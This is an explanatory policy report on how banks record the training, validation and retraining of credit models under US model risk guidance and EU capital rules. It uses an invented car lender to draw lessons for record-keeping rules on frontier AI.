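# Records of how machine-learning models are trained in finance, and what they offer frontier AI rules

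## What a training record contains and who reads it

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, how much capital to hold against losses and which card payments look like fraud. Trading firms use algorithms that automatically set the price, timing or size of orders. Regulators mostly use the word "model" to mean a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A training record is the set of documents, logs and stored files that show how a firm built a model, what data and tests it used, and who made the decisions.

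American bank regulators issued guidance on checking models in 2000. The Federal Reserve's letter *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) extended it to how banks build, use and govern models. Regulators replaced the letter in April 2026. Lawmakers have begun to ask frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) for information about training, and finance is an obvious place to look for precedents.

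### From training to retraining

Take an invented lender that grants car loans and wants to know each applicant's chance of defaulting within twelve months. It chooses nine facts about the applicant, such as income and existing debt, and a standard formula called logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉

Here p is the estimated probability of default, the x's are the applicant's details and the b's are the model's parameters. Training, also called fitting, means searching for the values of b that make the defaults and repayments among the lender's past loans most probable. The lender then refuses any applicant whose p is above 5%.

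Before using the model, the developers test it on loans that were not used to fit it, because a model can memorise its training data and still predict badly. An out-of-sample test uses loans set aside from the training data. An out-of-time test uses loans from a different period and is usually harder, because the economy and the applicants have changed. Reviewers, usually people who did not build the model, then validate it by critically checking that it is sound and fit for its use.

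*AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank's (ECB) summary of what 13 banks told it, reports that deployed models mostly supported human loan officers, but that banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. After deployment, banks monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers do and checking whether new applicants still resemble earlier ones. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reports that some local banks set one threshold for retraining a model and another for rebuilding it entirely.

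Retraining means fitting the model again on new data. If only the parameters change, it is usually called recalibration. Recalibration can change a lending decision even when the applicant's details stay the same. Suppose an applicant's details give s = −3.0 under the first-quarter parameters, and therefore a default probability of 4.7%, and the lender approves her loan. Under the second-quarter parameters, the same details give s = −2.8 and a probability of 5.7%, and the lender turns her down.

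Most of the banks MAS looked at required their control functions to approve material changes, meaning those large enough to need new testing, approval or a new record. The banks gave a new model architecture or training technique as examples. Retraining on more recent data might need only a check that performance had not worsened. By that standard, the change that led to the applicant being refused a loan was minor.

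Retraining in banks is still mostly a distinct event. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 European banks in its sample let a model keep learning by itself once in use, because they wanted models to stay stable and auditable. The sample is small and the banks were describing their own practices. In Singapore, some banks did allow automatic updates for uses such as fraud detection, where criminals change their behaviour quickly, but they limited those updates, for instance by allowing new data but not a new architecture.

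### Three kinds of record

People write explanatory documents: the statement of purpose, the account of the data, the list of assumptions and known weaknesses, and the validator's report. A good test of these documents, from the 2011 letter, is whether they "allow parties unfamiliar with a model to understand how the model operates". They are the natural place to record reasons, and a dated document is decent evidence of what its writer knew and argued at the time. It is much weaker evidence about the model itself, because nothing in the text ties it to the file that scores applicants. Documents also go out of date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes published model summaries as snapshots, which staff typically compile by hand for a particular release. If a model is retrained every quarter, a year-old document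 may be four versions behind.

Automatic logs record events as they happen, such as a training run starting at 09:14 with certain settings, or version 12 replacing version 11 on a certain morning. They show the order of events, so they can establish which version was live when the lender refused a particular person. But Ojewale and colleagues point out that engineering logs often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. They propose an audit trail, a single time-ordered ledger that puts approvals and waivers next to the technical events and makes later tampering detectable.

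Their example is an imaginary bank whose mortgage chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The reviewers need to know which version answered, with what settings and on whose authority, but that information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The scenario illustrates the problem but does not measure it. Logs also have a more basic weakness, because they contain only what somebody set them up to capture, and an administrator can edit an ordinary log.

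Stored files are used to rebuild the model: a frozen copy of the training data (a data snapshot), the exact version of the code, and the fitted parameters. With the parameters and the scoring code, an investigator can run an old application through the old model and see the score it produced. With the data and training code as well, the investigator can try to refit the model from scratch, which fails more often than people expect. In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues (2022) examined more than 1,000 results from 168 research teams. Running each team's own code on the same raw data gave exactly the same result only 52% of the time, and the teams had strongly overestimated how reproducible their work was. They were academics working without a bank's controls, so the figure doesn't apply directly to banks, but it suggests that a firm should try the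 rebuild before it relies on the files.

Firms often store a hash with each file, a short fingerprint computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a hash authenticates the file but does not show how it was produced. They add that rerunning the training of a large neural network may not settle the question, because small differences in the order of calculations build up over millions of steps and two runs of the same procedure end with different parameters. A rerun that fails to match therefore proves nothing, and the record the firm made during training becomes the only authoritative account of it. The nine-input loan formula mostly avoids this problem because its fit on fixed data normally has one best answer, which repeated runs should reach, so stored files can prove more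 about simple models like this one than about the largest models.

### The record of one quarterly retraining

Suppose the invented lender retrains its model on 1 April 2026. The entries on data, code and model choice below follow what MAS found banks commonly documenting, and the others are what an investigator would need in order to connect the model to decisions and people. A full record would hold:

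- The reason for retraining, which is either the quarterly schedule or a monitoring threshold that the old version crossed, with the figures.
- A data snapshot and its hash. It covers 218,000 loans that the lender granted between April 2022 and March 2025, all old enough to show a full year of repayments. A note gives the source of each field and says which loans the staff left out and why.
- The split: 160,000 loans for training, 40,000 set aside at random for testing, and the 18,000 most recent for the out-of-time test.
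- The code, the versions of the software packages, the settings, and the random seed, a starting number that lets someone repeat the random steps exactly.
- Every candidate model with its test results, including the rejected ones. The lender tried the old formula with new parameters, the same formula with postcode added, and a more complex model made of decision trees. The trees predicted best, but staff could not explain individual refusals well enough. Postcode helped a little, but it could stand in for ethnicity. The plain formula won.
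- The old and new parameters, and a count of last quarter's applicants who would have got a different answer.
- Results for different groups of borrowers, next to pass marks that developers and validators agreed beforehand.
- The validator's report, with objections and the developers' replies.
- The name and position of the person who approved the new version, the date, and any conditions.
- The minute at which the new version took over, and a working copy of the old one in case the lender has to go back.

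Records of rejected models are probably the easiest items on this list to throw away. If developers try forty models on the same test loans and keep the best, part of its score is luck, and a reader who sees only that model can't allow for the luck. The rejected models also show what alternatives the firm knew about. If it turned down a fairer model with nearly the same accuracy, the record should show who made that decision and why. The technical word for this kind of history is *provenance*, and *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) includes the comparison and selection of models, with person and date, among the things to record. Software can write most of the other entries every quarter, but a person has to write down the reasons for rejecting a model.

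### Who reads it

The firm's own validators use the record most. They need nearly everything in it, including the code, the data and the failed candidate models, because their job is to find what the developers missed. In the MAS review, one bank independently validated all its AI, while most of the others did so only for higher-risk models and used peer review for the rest.

Internal auditors have the narrower task of checking whether the firm followed its own procedure. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 letter in April 2026, says that auditors generally would not repeat the validators' work. Auditors mostly need dates, sign-offs and evidence that someone dealt with objections.

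A supervisor is a public authority that examines firms continuously and largely in confidence, without waiting for a breach. Its examiners may face hundreds of models at one bank, so they start with the model inventory, a firm-wide list of models with their purpose, owner, status and validation dates, and then choose some models to read about in more detail. They can also question the people who built the models, so a record that lacks detail hinders them less than it would an outsider.

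A court reads the record to resolve one dispute about past events. In a discrimination case, the judge wants to know how the lender's model treated a particular applicant on a particular date, and what the lender knew then. An explanation the firm writes after being sued is much less useful than a record made at the time, so the court needs the right version of that record to still exist, unchanged, years later.

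The refused applicant needs the main reasons for her own refusal, in words she can check against the facts. She has little use for 218,000 rows of data. The lender can give those reasons accurately only if it knows which version of the model scored her. A description of how the model behaves in general isn't enough, because the factors that matter most across all applicants may not be the ones that led to her refusal. The public, including journalists and researchers, needs general information about what the firm uses models for, what sort of data goes into them, and how results differ between groups.

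Sometimes the firm that relies on a model can't read its training record either. If the firm buys or licenses the model from another company (a vendor model), the seller may keep the code and training data secret. MAS found the same problem with generative AI. Banks mostly used other companies' models and could lack details of the training data and tests.

### Guidance, rules and publication

The force of a demand for records depends on its legal form. A rule, or regulation, creates a legal duty, while guidance only sets out what a regulator expects. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) allows examiners to cite guidance as an example of sound practice, but not to criticise an American bank for "non-compliance" with it. Any criticism has to name a specific practice or condition that could, for example, endanger the bank, harm consumers or lead to a breach of law. The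 document is itself a rule, and it binds the Federal Reserve. Two public-interest groups opposed it during the consultation, and one of them argued that banks would feel freer to ignore guidance. The Federal Reserve replied that it was giving up none of its powers over unsafe banks.

Suppose the invented lender is a bank and has lost the approver's name. If a rule requires the name, its absence is a breach. If the name is only expected under guidance, an examiner has to show that the gap is part of a practice that puts the bank or its customers at risk. That seems manageable if the bank has no records at all, but quite hard if a single file is missing. Regulators elsewhere use guidance too. MAS issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, which take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

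Giving a supervisor access also differs from publishing, although people call both "transparency". A supervisor can read customers' data and trade secrets, ask follow-up questions and come back next year. Competitors and opposing lawyers can read a published document too, so the firm removes the sensitive parts and words the rest carefully. The large advantage of publication is that anyone can test the firm's claims against what they see. With confidential access, outsiders have to trust that the supervisor read and understood the file.

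Four questions bring out most of the differences between one set of requirements and another:

1. What must the firm record? A demand for "adequate documentation" and a demand for the code, data and parameters lead to very different archives.
2. Does retraining trigger a new record? If only material changes count, a model can drift a long way through small updates that nobody writes up.
3. Who may read the record, and do they have to ask for it first?
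4. What follows if the record is missing? The answer may be a fine, a lost permission, a private rebuke or nothing.

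## United States: guidance on bank models from 2011 to 2026

From April 2011 to April 2026, a single 21-page document set out most of what American regulators expected of banks' models. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with national charters, issued the same text as OCC 2011-12, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. The document was only guidance, although the capital rules for some large banks had their own validation requirements.

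The regulators were worried about "model risk", the harm that follows when a bank acts on a model that is wrong or misused. For example, the invented car lender from the previous section could cause harm by using a sound car-loan model for motorcycle loans. The regulators defined a model broadly, as any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn inputs into a quantitative estimate, even if the inputs were expert opinions.

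### What banks had to write down

The 2011 text is best known for its test that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it from the documents. Elsewhere in the text, the Federal Reserve and the OCC explained what this meant in practice. Developers should begin by stating the model's purpose, then explain the theory, mathematics and merits of their method and compare it with alternatives. They should show that the data suited the model and identify any substitute data. If the car lender had no repayment history for electric cars and used data on petrol cars instead, it should have recorded this and its reasons in the model's file. The file should also contain the test plans, the results with commentary, and any adjustments staff made to the output using their judgement.

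The regulators observed that people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, so they told banks to give them incentives to do it. They also wanted managers who chose a model to record the information that led to the choice.

The regulators were stricter about computer code. Only approved people should be able to alter it, and the bank should log every change so that auditors could check it. The regulators singled out spreadsheets as especially prone to error. A year later, in 2012, JPMorgan suffered trading losses that involved a risk model run on spreadsheets. Banks also had to track overrides, where staff set a model's answer aside. If overrides were frequent or regularly beat the model, that was a sign the model needed rebuilding.

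The inventory tied all this together. It covered models in use, under development and recently retired, and for each one the regulators suggested recording:

- its purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions
- its inputs and their sources, including other models that fed into it
- its outputs and what the bank used them for
- whether it was working properly, and when staff last updated it
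- any exceptions to the bank's policy
- the names of the people responsible for development and validation
- the dates of past and planned validation work, and how long the bank expected the model to stay valid

Each variant that needed its own validation got its own entry in the list, so an examiner could quickly see which models nobody had checked for three years.

The standard set high expectations for explaining a model but did little to ensure that a bank could reconstruct one later. The regulators named no retention period and did not mention keeping a frozen copy of the training data or the parameters of superseded versions. A bank could probably have met every documentation expectation in the text and still been unable to reproduce the score it gave an applicant two years earlier.

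### Validation and effective challenge

The regulators divided validation into three elements. The car lender's model shows what each involves.

Reviewers evaluate **conceptual soundness** by reading the developers' evidence and then testing it. One common test is sensitivity analysis, in which reviewers change an input slightly and see how much the output changes. If an applicant's estimated chance of default jumps from 4% to 11% when her income falls by ten dollars a month, the model is unstable.

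**Ongoing monitoring** starts once the model is in use. Staff check that its input data are still accurate and that the code follows the design, and they compare its scores with an outside benchmark, such as a credit bureau's scores. A close match is some evidence that the model works, but both sets of scores could contain the same error.

**Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. Its usual form, back-testing, tests the model on a period that its developers did not use to build it. Suppose the lender made 10,000 loans to people with an estimated default probability of 4%. It should expect about 400 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, so with a good model the count would fall between roughly 360 and 440 in 95 years out of 100. A count of 520 would warrant investigation. Defaults cluster in a recession,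 which makes this range too narrow. This is one reason the regulators asked banks to document their choice of test as well as its result.

Banks had to review each model at least once a year, but the review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough. Full revalidation at a fixed interval was only "generally good practice".

Several passages of the 2011 guidance covered retraining. A bank that materially changed a model's structure or technique had to validate the new version before using it. If the car lender had moved from its formula to decision trees, it would have had to repeat the whole process. For recalibration alone, the regulators wanted an independent review, and they recommended running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with real outcomes. The passage on independent review dealt with models whose results had drifted out of range,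 so a bank could have argued that it didn't apply to a routine quarterly refit. Still, the guidance covered small updates more fully than the practice that the Monetary Authority of Singapore later found at some banks.

Behind the three elements stood a principle that the regulators called **effective challenge**, meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on three things:

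- *Incentives.* A validator whose bonus rises with the number of car loans has a reason to let a lenient model through.
- *Competence.* The validator has to understand the mathematics and the lending business.
- *Influence.* Somebody has to act on the objections, so the validator needs formal authority, standing in the firm and the backing of senior managers.

The regulators said that validators should generally be people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the verdict. But they treated this separation as a means to an end. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent person reviewed it critically, and control staff should have the power to restrict a model's use. In the regulators' view, the best evidence that validation had influence was a pattern of cases in which it had led the bank to change a model or how it used one. This test is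 sensible because a bank can have a large validation department and a full set of reports without ever having turned a model down.

### Models bought from vendors

In 2011, regulators accepted that a bank could not read the code of a model it bought, but they still expected the bank to check the model. The bank should require the vendor to supply "developmental evidence" on the product's components, design and intended use, along with test results and a plain account of where the product might fail. It should find out what data the vendor had used and whether they were representative of its own customers. It also had to validate its own use of the product, relying more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks where it could not inspect the model's workings, and document every choice it made in customising the product. It needed a plan in case the vendor closed or the contract ended.

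The regulators therefore influenced vendors through the banks that bought from them. They gave vendors no direct instructions, but a vendor that refused to supply evidence could find banks unable to justify buying from it. The strength of this pressure presumably depends on which side needs the deal more, so a large bank can press a small scoring company much harder than a small bank can press a large software firm.

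### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change to national banks, the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk, its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Six months earlier, in *Model Risk Management* (2025), the OCC had already loosened one expectation by letting community banks decide how often to validate their models and stating that its guidance did not require annual validation.

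| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Enough detail for a stranger to understand the model, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate" documentation, with no stated level of detail |
| Code changes | Only approved people alter code, and the bank logs every change | No equivalent passage |
| Inventory | A suggested set of entries, including names, dates and retired models | "Common industry practice"; enough information to understand the risks |
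| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model's purpose, method and rate of change |
| Recalibration | Independent review, and a side-by-side test of old and new versions | An option when performance slips; no separate review |
| Use before validation | For lack of data or similar limits, with the reason documented and other controls in place | Also for urgent business needs, with closer attention to limitations |
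| Vendor models | The bank requires evidence and test results from the vendor | The bank develops an understanding of the model and monitors it |

The passage on documentation shrank from three paragraphs to two sentences, in which the Federal Reserve says that documents help with continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and repairing faulty models. It no longer says that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it from the documents, so banks have no stated standard for how much detail is enough. Other parts of the text still call for some documentation. For example, validators still assess and document the main design choices, assumptions and data selection.

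The new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The car lender's nine-input formula probably still counts because it rests on statistical theory, although a bank could argue that it isn't "complex". For models that a bank judges immaterial, it may be enough to identify them, monitor them and watch for conditions that would make them material.

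Whether the guidance applies to a bank now depends largely on the bank's size. The 2011 guidance applied to all banks that the Federal Reserve and the OCC supervised, in proportion to their use of models, and the FDIC's 2017 version generally left out banks with under $1 billion in assets. The 2026 text is "expected to be most relevant" to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The great majority of American banks are smaller than that, though the guidance may still apply to those with many complex models.

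The agencies kept the idea of independence but shifted the emphasis. Effective challenge still calls for expertise, standing and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 guidance also said that independence should be judged by results, but the agencies have dropped its default that validators should generally be people with no part in building or using the model. A bank that merges its modelling and validation teams to save money would need to justify the decision much less now than in 2015.

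The most quoted sentence of the new guidance states that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Legally, this added little to the Federal Reserve's 2021 rule on guidance. A footnote to the sentence says the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

### Generative AI and the examiners' framework

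The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to rely on their own governance to choose suitable controls. The guidance covers other machine learning, so it applies to a decision-tree model that approves car loans but not to a generative chatbot that talks customers through the same loans. In April the agencies also said they planned to publish "in the near future" a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to banks' use of AI. That request would only collect comments and would not by itself give banks any new duty.

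Examiners kept asking about AI in the meantime. Quartz (2026) reported in June that they were extending their existing tools on model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection to cover it. They paid particular attention to whether AI tools used information without authorization, and expected banks to have a plan for leaving a vendor whose system had been compromised.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners. The title follows an executive order published that October, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The OCC uses the new term for the technologies that the old one covered, plus their promise and advancing capabilities, rather than for a machine cleverer than people. The term can cover ordinary fraud-detection software, although the OCC notes that the framework is more applicable to generative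 and agentic systems, because the April guidance deals with the rest.

The framework creates no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework lists things an examiner might consider, in sixteen components, and usually words them with "may".

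*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes fairly full documentation. Before a system goes live, and again after a material change, a bank may document the system's intended and excluded uses, who can use it, which data and systems it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must intervene. The bank's inventory may link these limits to the system's owner and provenance. Data governance may also cover data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. For an AI agent, these records are arguably as useful as an account of its training, because much of the damage it could do depends on its permissions.

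The OCC says some of the established principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with adjustments. A bank may vary how often, how much and how independently it tests a system, depending on how serious a failure would be, how fast the system changes, and whether it gives different answers to the same question. The bank may also take into account that it relies on a model that someone else continuously updates. Such updates are a problem for any record based on versions, because a bank can validate another company's model in March and be using a different one in April without having changed anything itself.

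The OCC groups vendor risk with documentation and auditability under "assurance", which it describes as evidence that controls continue to work. This makes sense for vendor risk because a bank that rents a model from a frontier developer needs evidence that only the developer can supply, but the framework gives the bank no new right to obtain that evidence.

The OCC's framework suggests that banks classify systems by the consequences of failure, how much power the system is given and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach seems better than that of the April guidance, SR 26-2, which generally doesn't count software that follows fixed rules as a model.

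State regulators had acted earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported on 16 September that their umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, though the four largest hold national charters. The playbook could still matter a good deal for small banks, most of which the federal guidance is not expected to reach.

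### The argument over the change

Banks had complained about the old guidance for years. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying that the guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and harmed banks' ability to innovate. As examples, the blog says that banks could not find out whether adding a language model to a product made that product a "model", and that validation teams were applying fixed yearly cycles to models that updated in real time. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, also told the White House science office that a lack of regulatory clarity was a barrier to AI.

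The complaint about yearly cycles is partly justified. A yearly review is poorly suited to a system that changes every day, and re-documenting stable models leaves a team less time for risky ones. But the 2011 guidance called for effort in proportion to a model's importance, and it allowed the yearly review to end in a short note that nothing had changed. Some of the burden must therefore have come from how banks and examiners applied the guidance, which a shorter text does not necessarily fix. The 2026 guidance clearly excludes language models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves.

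The main argument against the change is that examiners and validators lose leverage. In 2015 or 2025, an examiner who wanted an example of sound practice could cite a passage that described a good inventory entry by entry. The 2026 text has much less to cite, and the handbook for national banks is gone too. When a business manager wants a model live quickly, a bank's own validators also have a harder time arguing that "the regulators expect this", because the new guidance explicitly carries no threat of criticism.

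Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance stopped short of rules. This is true of a model that has visibly gone wrong, because examiners still have the general power to act on unsafe practices. Documentation is a harder case because it is mainly useful for finding problems early, before anyone can show that a practice is unsafe, which is when that power is weakest.

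Neither side has offered much data on how many useful models the old paperwork delayed, for how long, or how many bad ones validators caught because of it. Without those numbers, and judging from the texts, I think it was reasonable to drop the fixed review schedule but not the standard of detail for documentation or the logging of code changes. A well-run team can keep both kinds of record with little effort, and they are very hard to recreate afterwards.

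### What is known about whether it worked

Even after fifteen years, outsiders have very little evidence for judging this regime, because federal regulators treat examination reports, ratings and related letters as confidential agency property. A bank may not publish them without permission. If an examiner told a bank in 2018 that its inventory was missing forty models, and the bank fixed it, the public would normally never find out.

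The secrecy makes banks more candid with examiners, and news of a weakness could start a run on deposits. But it also means that the public rarely sees when supervision succeeds. Formal enforcement orders are public, but they mostly cover cases in which private pressure had failed. A year with few orders could mean that banks kept good records or that examiners did not check them.

Secrecy also affects models that many banks share. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), on managing risks from outside suppliers, lists confidential supervisory information as one obstacle to sharing information. If examiners find a flaw in a vendor's model at one bank, that bank can't freely warn other banks that use the model.

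According to the website State of AI, a May 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the credit union regulator's model guidance covered only interest-rate risk and that the regulator had no legal authority to examine outside suppliers. This is good evidence of a gap in coverage, but it doesn't show how well the fuller guidance worked at banks. The website also reports, based on accounts from consultants and a bank lobby group, that examiners first ask for a complete inventory of AI systems, including those inside other companies' products. If so, the practice of asking for an inventory has outlasted the text that described it in detail. However, consultants who sell compliance services have an interest in making examiners sound demanding.

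Even if the examination files were open, it would be hard to tell how much the guidance changed what banks did. The regulators wrote in 2011 that many of the activities they described were already common in the industry. A bank that loses money on a bad model has its own reasons to check the next one, so some of what looks like compliance would have happened anyway. JPMorgan's losses show that the guidance could fail to prevent a serious error in its first year, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it failed.

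The 2011 text provides a basis for a better test. If validators have influence, banks will change some models because of validation, and those models can be counted. The agencies could collect from each large bank the number of models that validators examined in a year and the number they rejected, restricted or sent back, and publish the totals without naming anyone. A rejection rate near zero across the industry would suggest that validators were mostly producing paperwork.

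## European Union: bank capital models that need permission

A bank in the European Union needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own credit model to calculate how much capital it must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The law makes documentation a condition of that permission, so a bank with poor records can lose the use of the model. American guidance never imposed such a condition, and the EU rule is probably the strictest treatment of training records in finance.

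The main law is the Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, which EU lawmakers last overhauled in 2024. A bank without permission multiplies its loans by fixed percentages called risk weights. Most car loans have a risk weight of 75%, so €1 billion of them count as €750 million of risk-weighted assets, and the bank must hold at least 8% of that, or €60 million. A bank with permission uses the Internal Ratings Based approach. It supplies its own estimate of the probability of default, and a formula in the law turns the estimate into capital:

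K = L × [N((G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − p]

K is the capital for each euro lent, p is the probability of default, and L is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse. R describes how strongly borrowers tend to default together. The law sets R, which for car loans falls from 16% towards 3% as p rises. The term beginning with N estimates the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. The formula subtracts p because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from provisions.

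Suppose the invented car lender is a euro-area bank with €1 billion of loans, a p of 4% for every loan and an L of 50%. The bad-year default rate is 15.6% and K is 5.8%, so the bank needs about €58 million of capital. If a new version of the model put p at 2% for the same borrowers, the requirement would fall to about €52 million. The bank therefore gains from low estimates, which was not true of most models under the American guidance.

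### Documentation as a condition

Supervisors give permission for a whole "rating system", meaning the model together with its data collection, controls and computer systems. Under *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013, Article 175* (2013), the bank must document:

- the design and operation of the system, including who rates borrowers and how often staff review the ratings
- its reasons for choosing the rating criteria, with the supporting analysis
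- all major changes, so that a supervisor can identify what the bank has altered since the last official review
- its definitions of default and loss
- the theory, assumptions, mathematics and data sources of any statistical model, and a testing process that includes out-of-sample and out-of-time tests
- the circumstances in which the model does not work well

Much of this resembles the American text of 2011. The duty to show what has changed since the last official review lets an examiner start with the changes instead of rereading the whole file. But Article 175 itself requires only a description of the data sources, not a preserved copy of the training data.

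The rule on vendor models is stricter than the American one. If a vendor withholds its method or data as trade secrets, the bank must still satisfy the supervisor that it meets every requirement of Article 175. A bank that can't do this should not use the vendor's model to calculate its capital requirements.

Article 176 also requires banks to store data. For loans to companies, they must keep each borrower's rating history and, for each rating, the date, the key data and method used, and the name of the person responsible. For car loans and other retail lending, they must keep the data used to sort loans into risk groups, their estimates, and the defaults that followed, but they don't have to name anyone responsible.

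*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013, Article 189* (2013) requires the bank's management body or one of its committees, together with senior management, to approve all material aspects of the rating process. The body or committee must also have a general understanding of the process. This makes it harder for directors to blame the modelling team when something goes wrong, although a general understanding is a weak requirement.

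A bank must keep meeting the conditions after it gets permission. The European Commission (2022), in its regulation on how supervisors should assess these models, stated that banks must comply with every requirement, however minor, at all times. A supervisor that finds a serious gap can demand a plan to fix it, raise the bank's capital requirement, or restrict or withdraw the permission.

Most of the file stays confidential, as in the United States. However, banks that use their own models must publish a yearly comparison of estimated default probabilities with actual default rates. This lets outsiders check roughly whether a bank's estimates have been too low, without seeing how it built its model.

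### Changes that need approval

A bank must notify its supervisor of every change to a rating system. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014, the bank puts each change into one of three groups. Material changes need the supervisor's permission first. For some smaller changes, the bank must give at least two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object and treat the change as material. The bank can report all other changes afterwards, at least once a year.

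The sorting is partly numerical. A change is material if it cuts risk-weighted assets by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group. A cut of at least 5% for the covered loans requires advance notice. Increases do not count towards these thresholds, even if the new version also refuses more applicants, because the rules are meant to stop banks from holding too little capital.

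The thresholds also allow larger changes in p than they seem to. For the car lender, lowering p from 4% to 3% would cut risk-weighted assets by only about 3%, and lowering it to 2% would cut them by about 11%. The 15% threshold would not apply until p fell to roughly 1.7%. The cuts are this small because the formula assumes that safer borrowers are more likely to default together, which offsets part of the reduction.

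For this reason, the lists of changes that count as material whatever their size are important. The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, and its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) would shorten these lists and replace much of the 2014 regulation. The EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026, but it has no legal force until the Commission adopts it and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. The consultancy KPMG's *IRB model changes* described it as still awaiting endorsement.

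The table applies the existing and proposed rules to changes that the car lender might make. It assumes that no numerical threshold applies.

| Change | 2014 regulation | Draft of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly refit that adds the latest year of data | Report afterwards | Report afterwards |
| Refit on new data every quarter | Two months' notice, though banks may have sought approval | Two months' notice |
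| Adding postcode as an input | Approval | Two months' notice, unless it fundamentally changes how the model ranks or groups borrowers |
| Replacing the formula with a large set of decision trees | Approval | Approval |
| Dropping a validation test of predictive power | Approval | Two months' notice |

The EBA wants fewer approvals because banks' requests have left supervisors too little time to investigate problems on their own initiative. Banks told the EBA that some approvals had taken several years. Such delays can be unsafe, since the bank may be waiting to replace a model known to be faulty. The EBA also considered requiring a change to meet both a numerical and a descriptive test before it counted as material, but found that relying entirely on the numerical test would have removed about 70% of changes from that category. It rejected the idea partly because a fundamental change may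 affect capital only at a later stage of the business cycle.

A weakness of the draft is that the bank decides how to measure a "fundamental" change in the ranking of borrowers and where to set the limit. The EBA would require independent reviewers inside the bank to check how it classifies each change, and the supervisor could disagree. But a bank that wants to avoid needing approval could still set a generous limit at the outset.

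### The quarterly retraining under these rules

The draft requires advance notice of any re-estimation on new or updated data that goes "beyond the annual inclusion of the latest observations". Quarterly retraining would probably require notice because it happens more than once a year, though the draft does not mention it.

If so, the lender could fit its model on 1 April but could not use it to calculate its capital requirements until June, a month before the next refit. It would send the supervisor four notices a year, and each version would be two months old when first used.

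With each notice, the lender would have to explain:

- why it changed the model, and in particular whether it was correcting a fault that its own reviewers or the supervisor had found
- who approved the change internally, and when
- why it put the change in that group, with an independent check of the decision
- how the change affected risk-weighted assets and, where relevant, the ranking and grouping of borrowers

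The supervisor would not automatically receive the validation report or the technical documents, which banks submit only when applying for approval. The draft also omits the model's current and previous version numbers, which a bank applying for approval supplies under the 2014 regulation. These numbers let an investigator match a written document to the right file.

The EBA has tried to stop banks from splitting one large change into several small ones. Changes of the same nature to one rating system count as a single change, unless they are part of a plan that takes more than a year and that the supervisor knows about. The lender could not easily make four 4% cuts in a year and claim that each was below the 5% threshold. This helps prevent drift through small updates.

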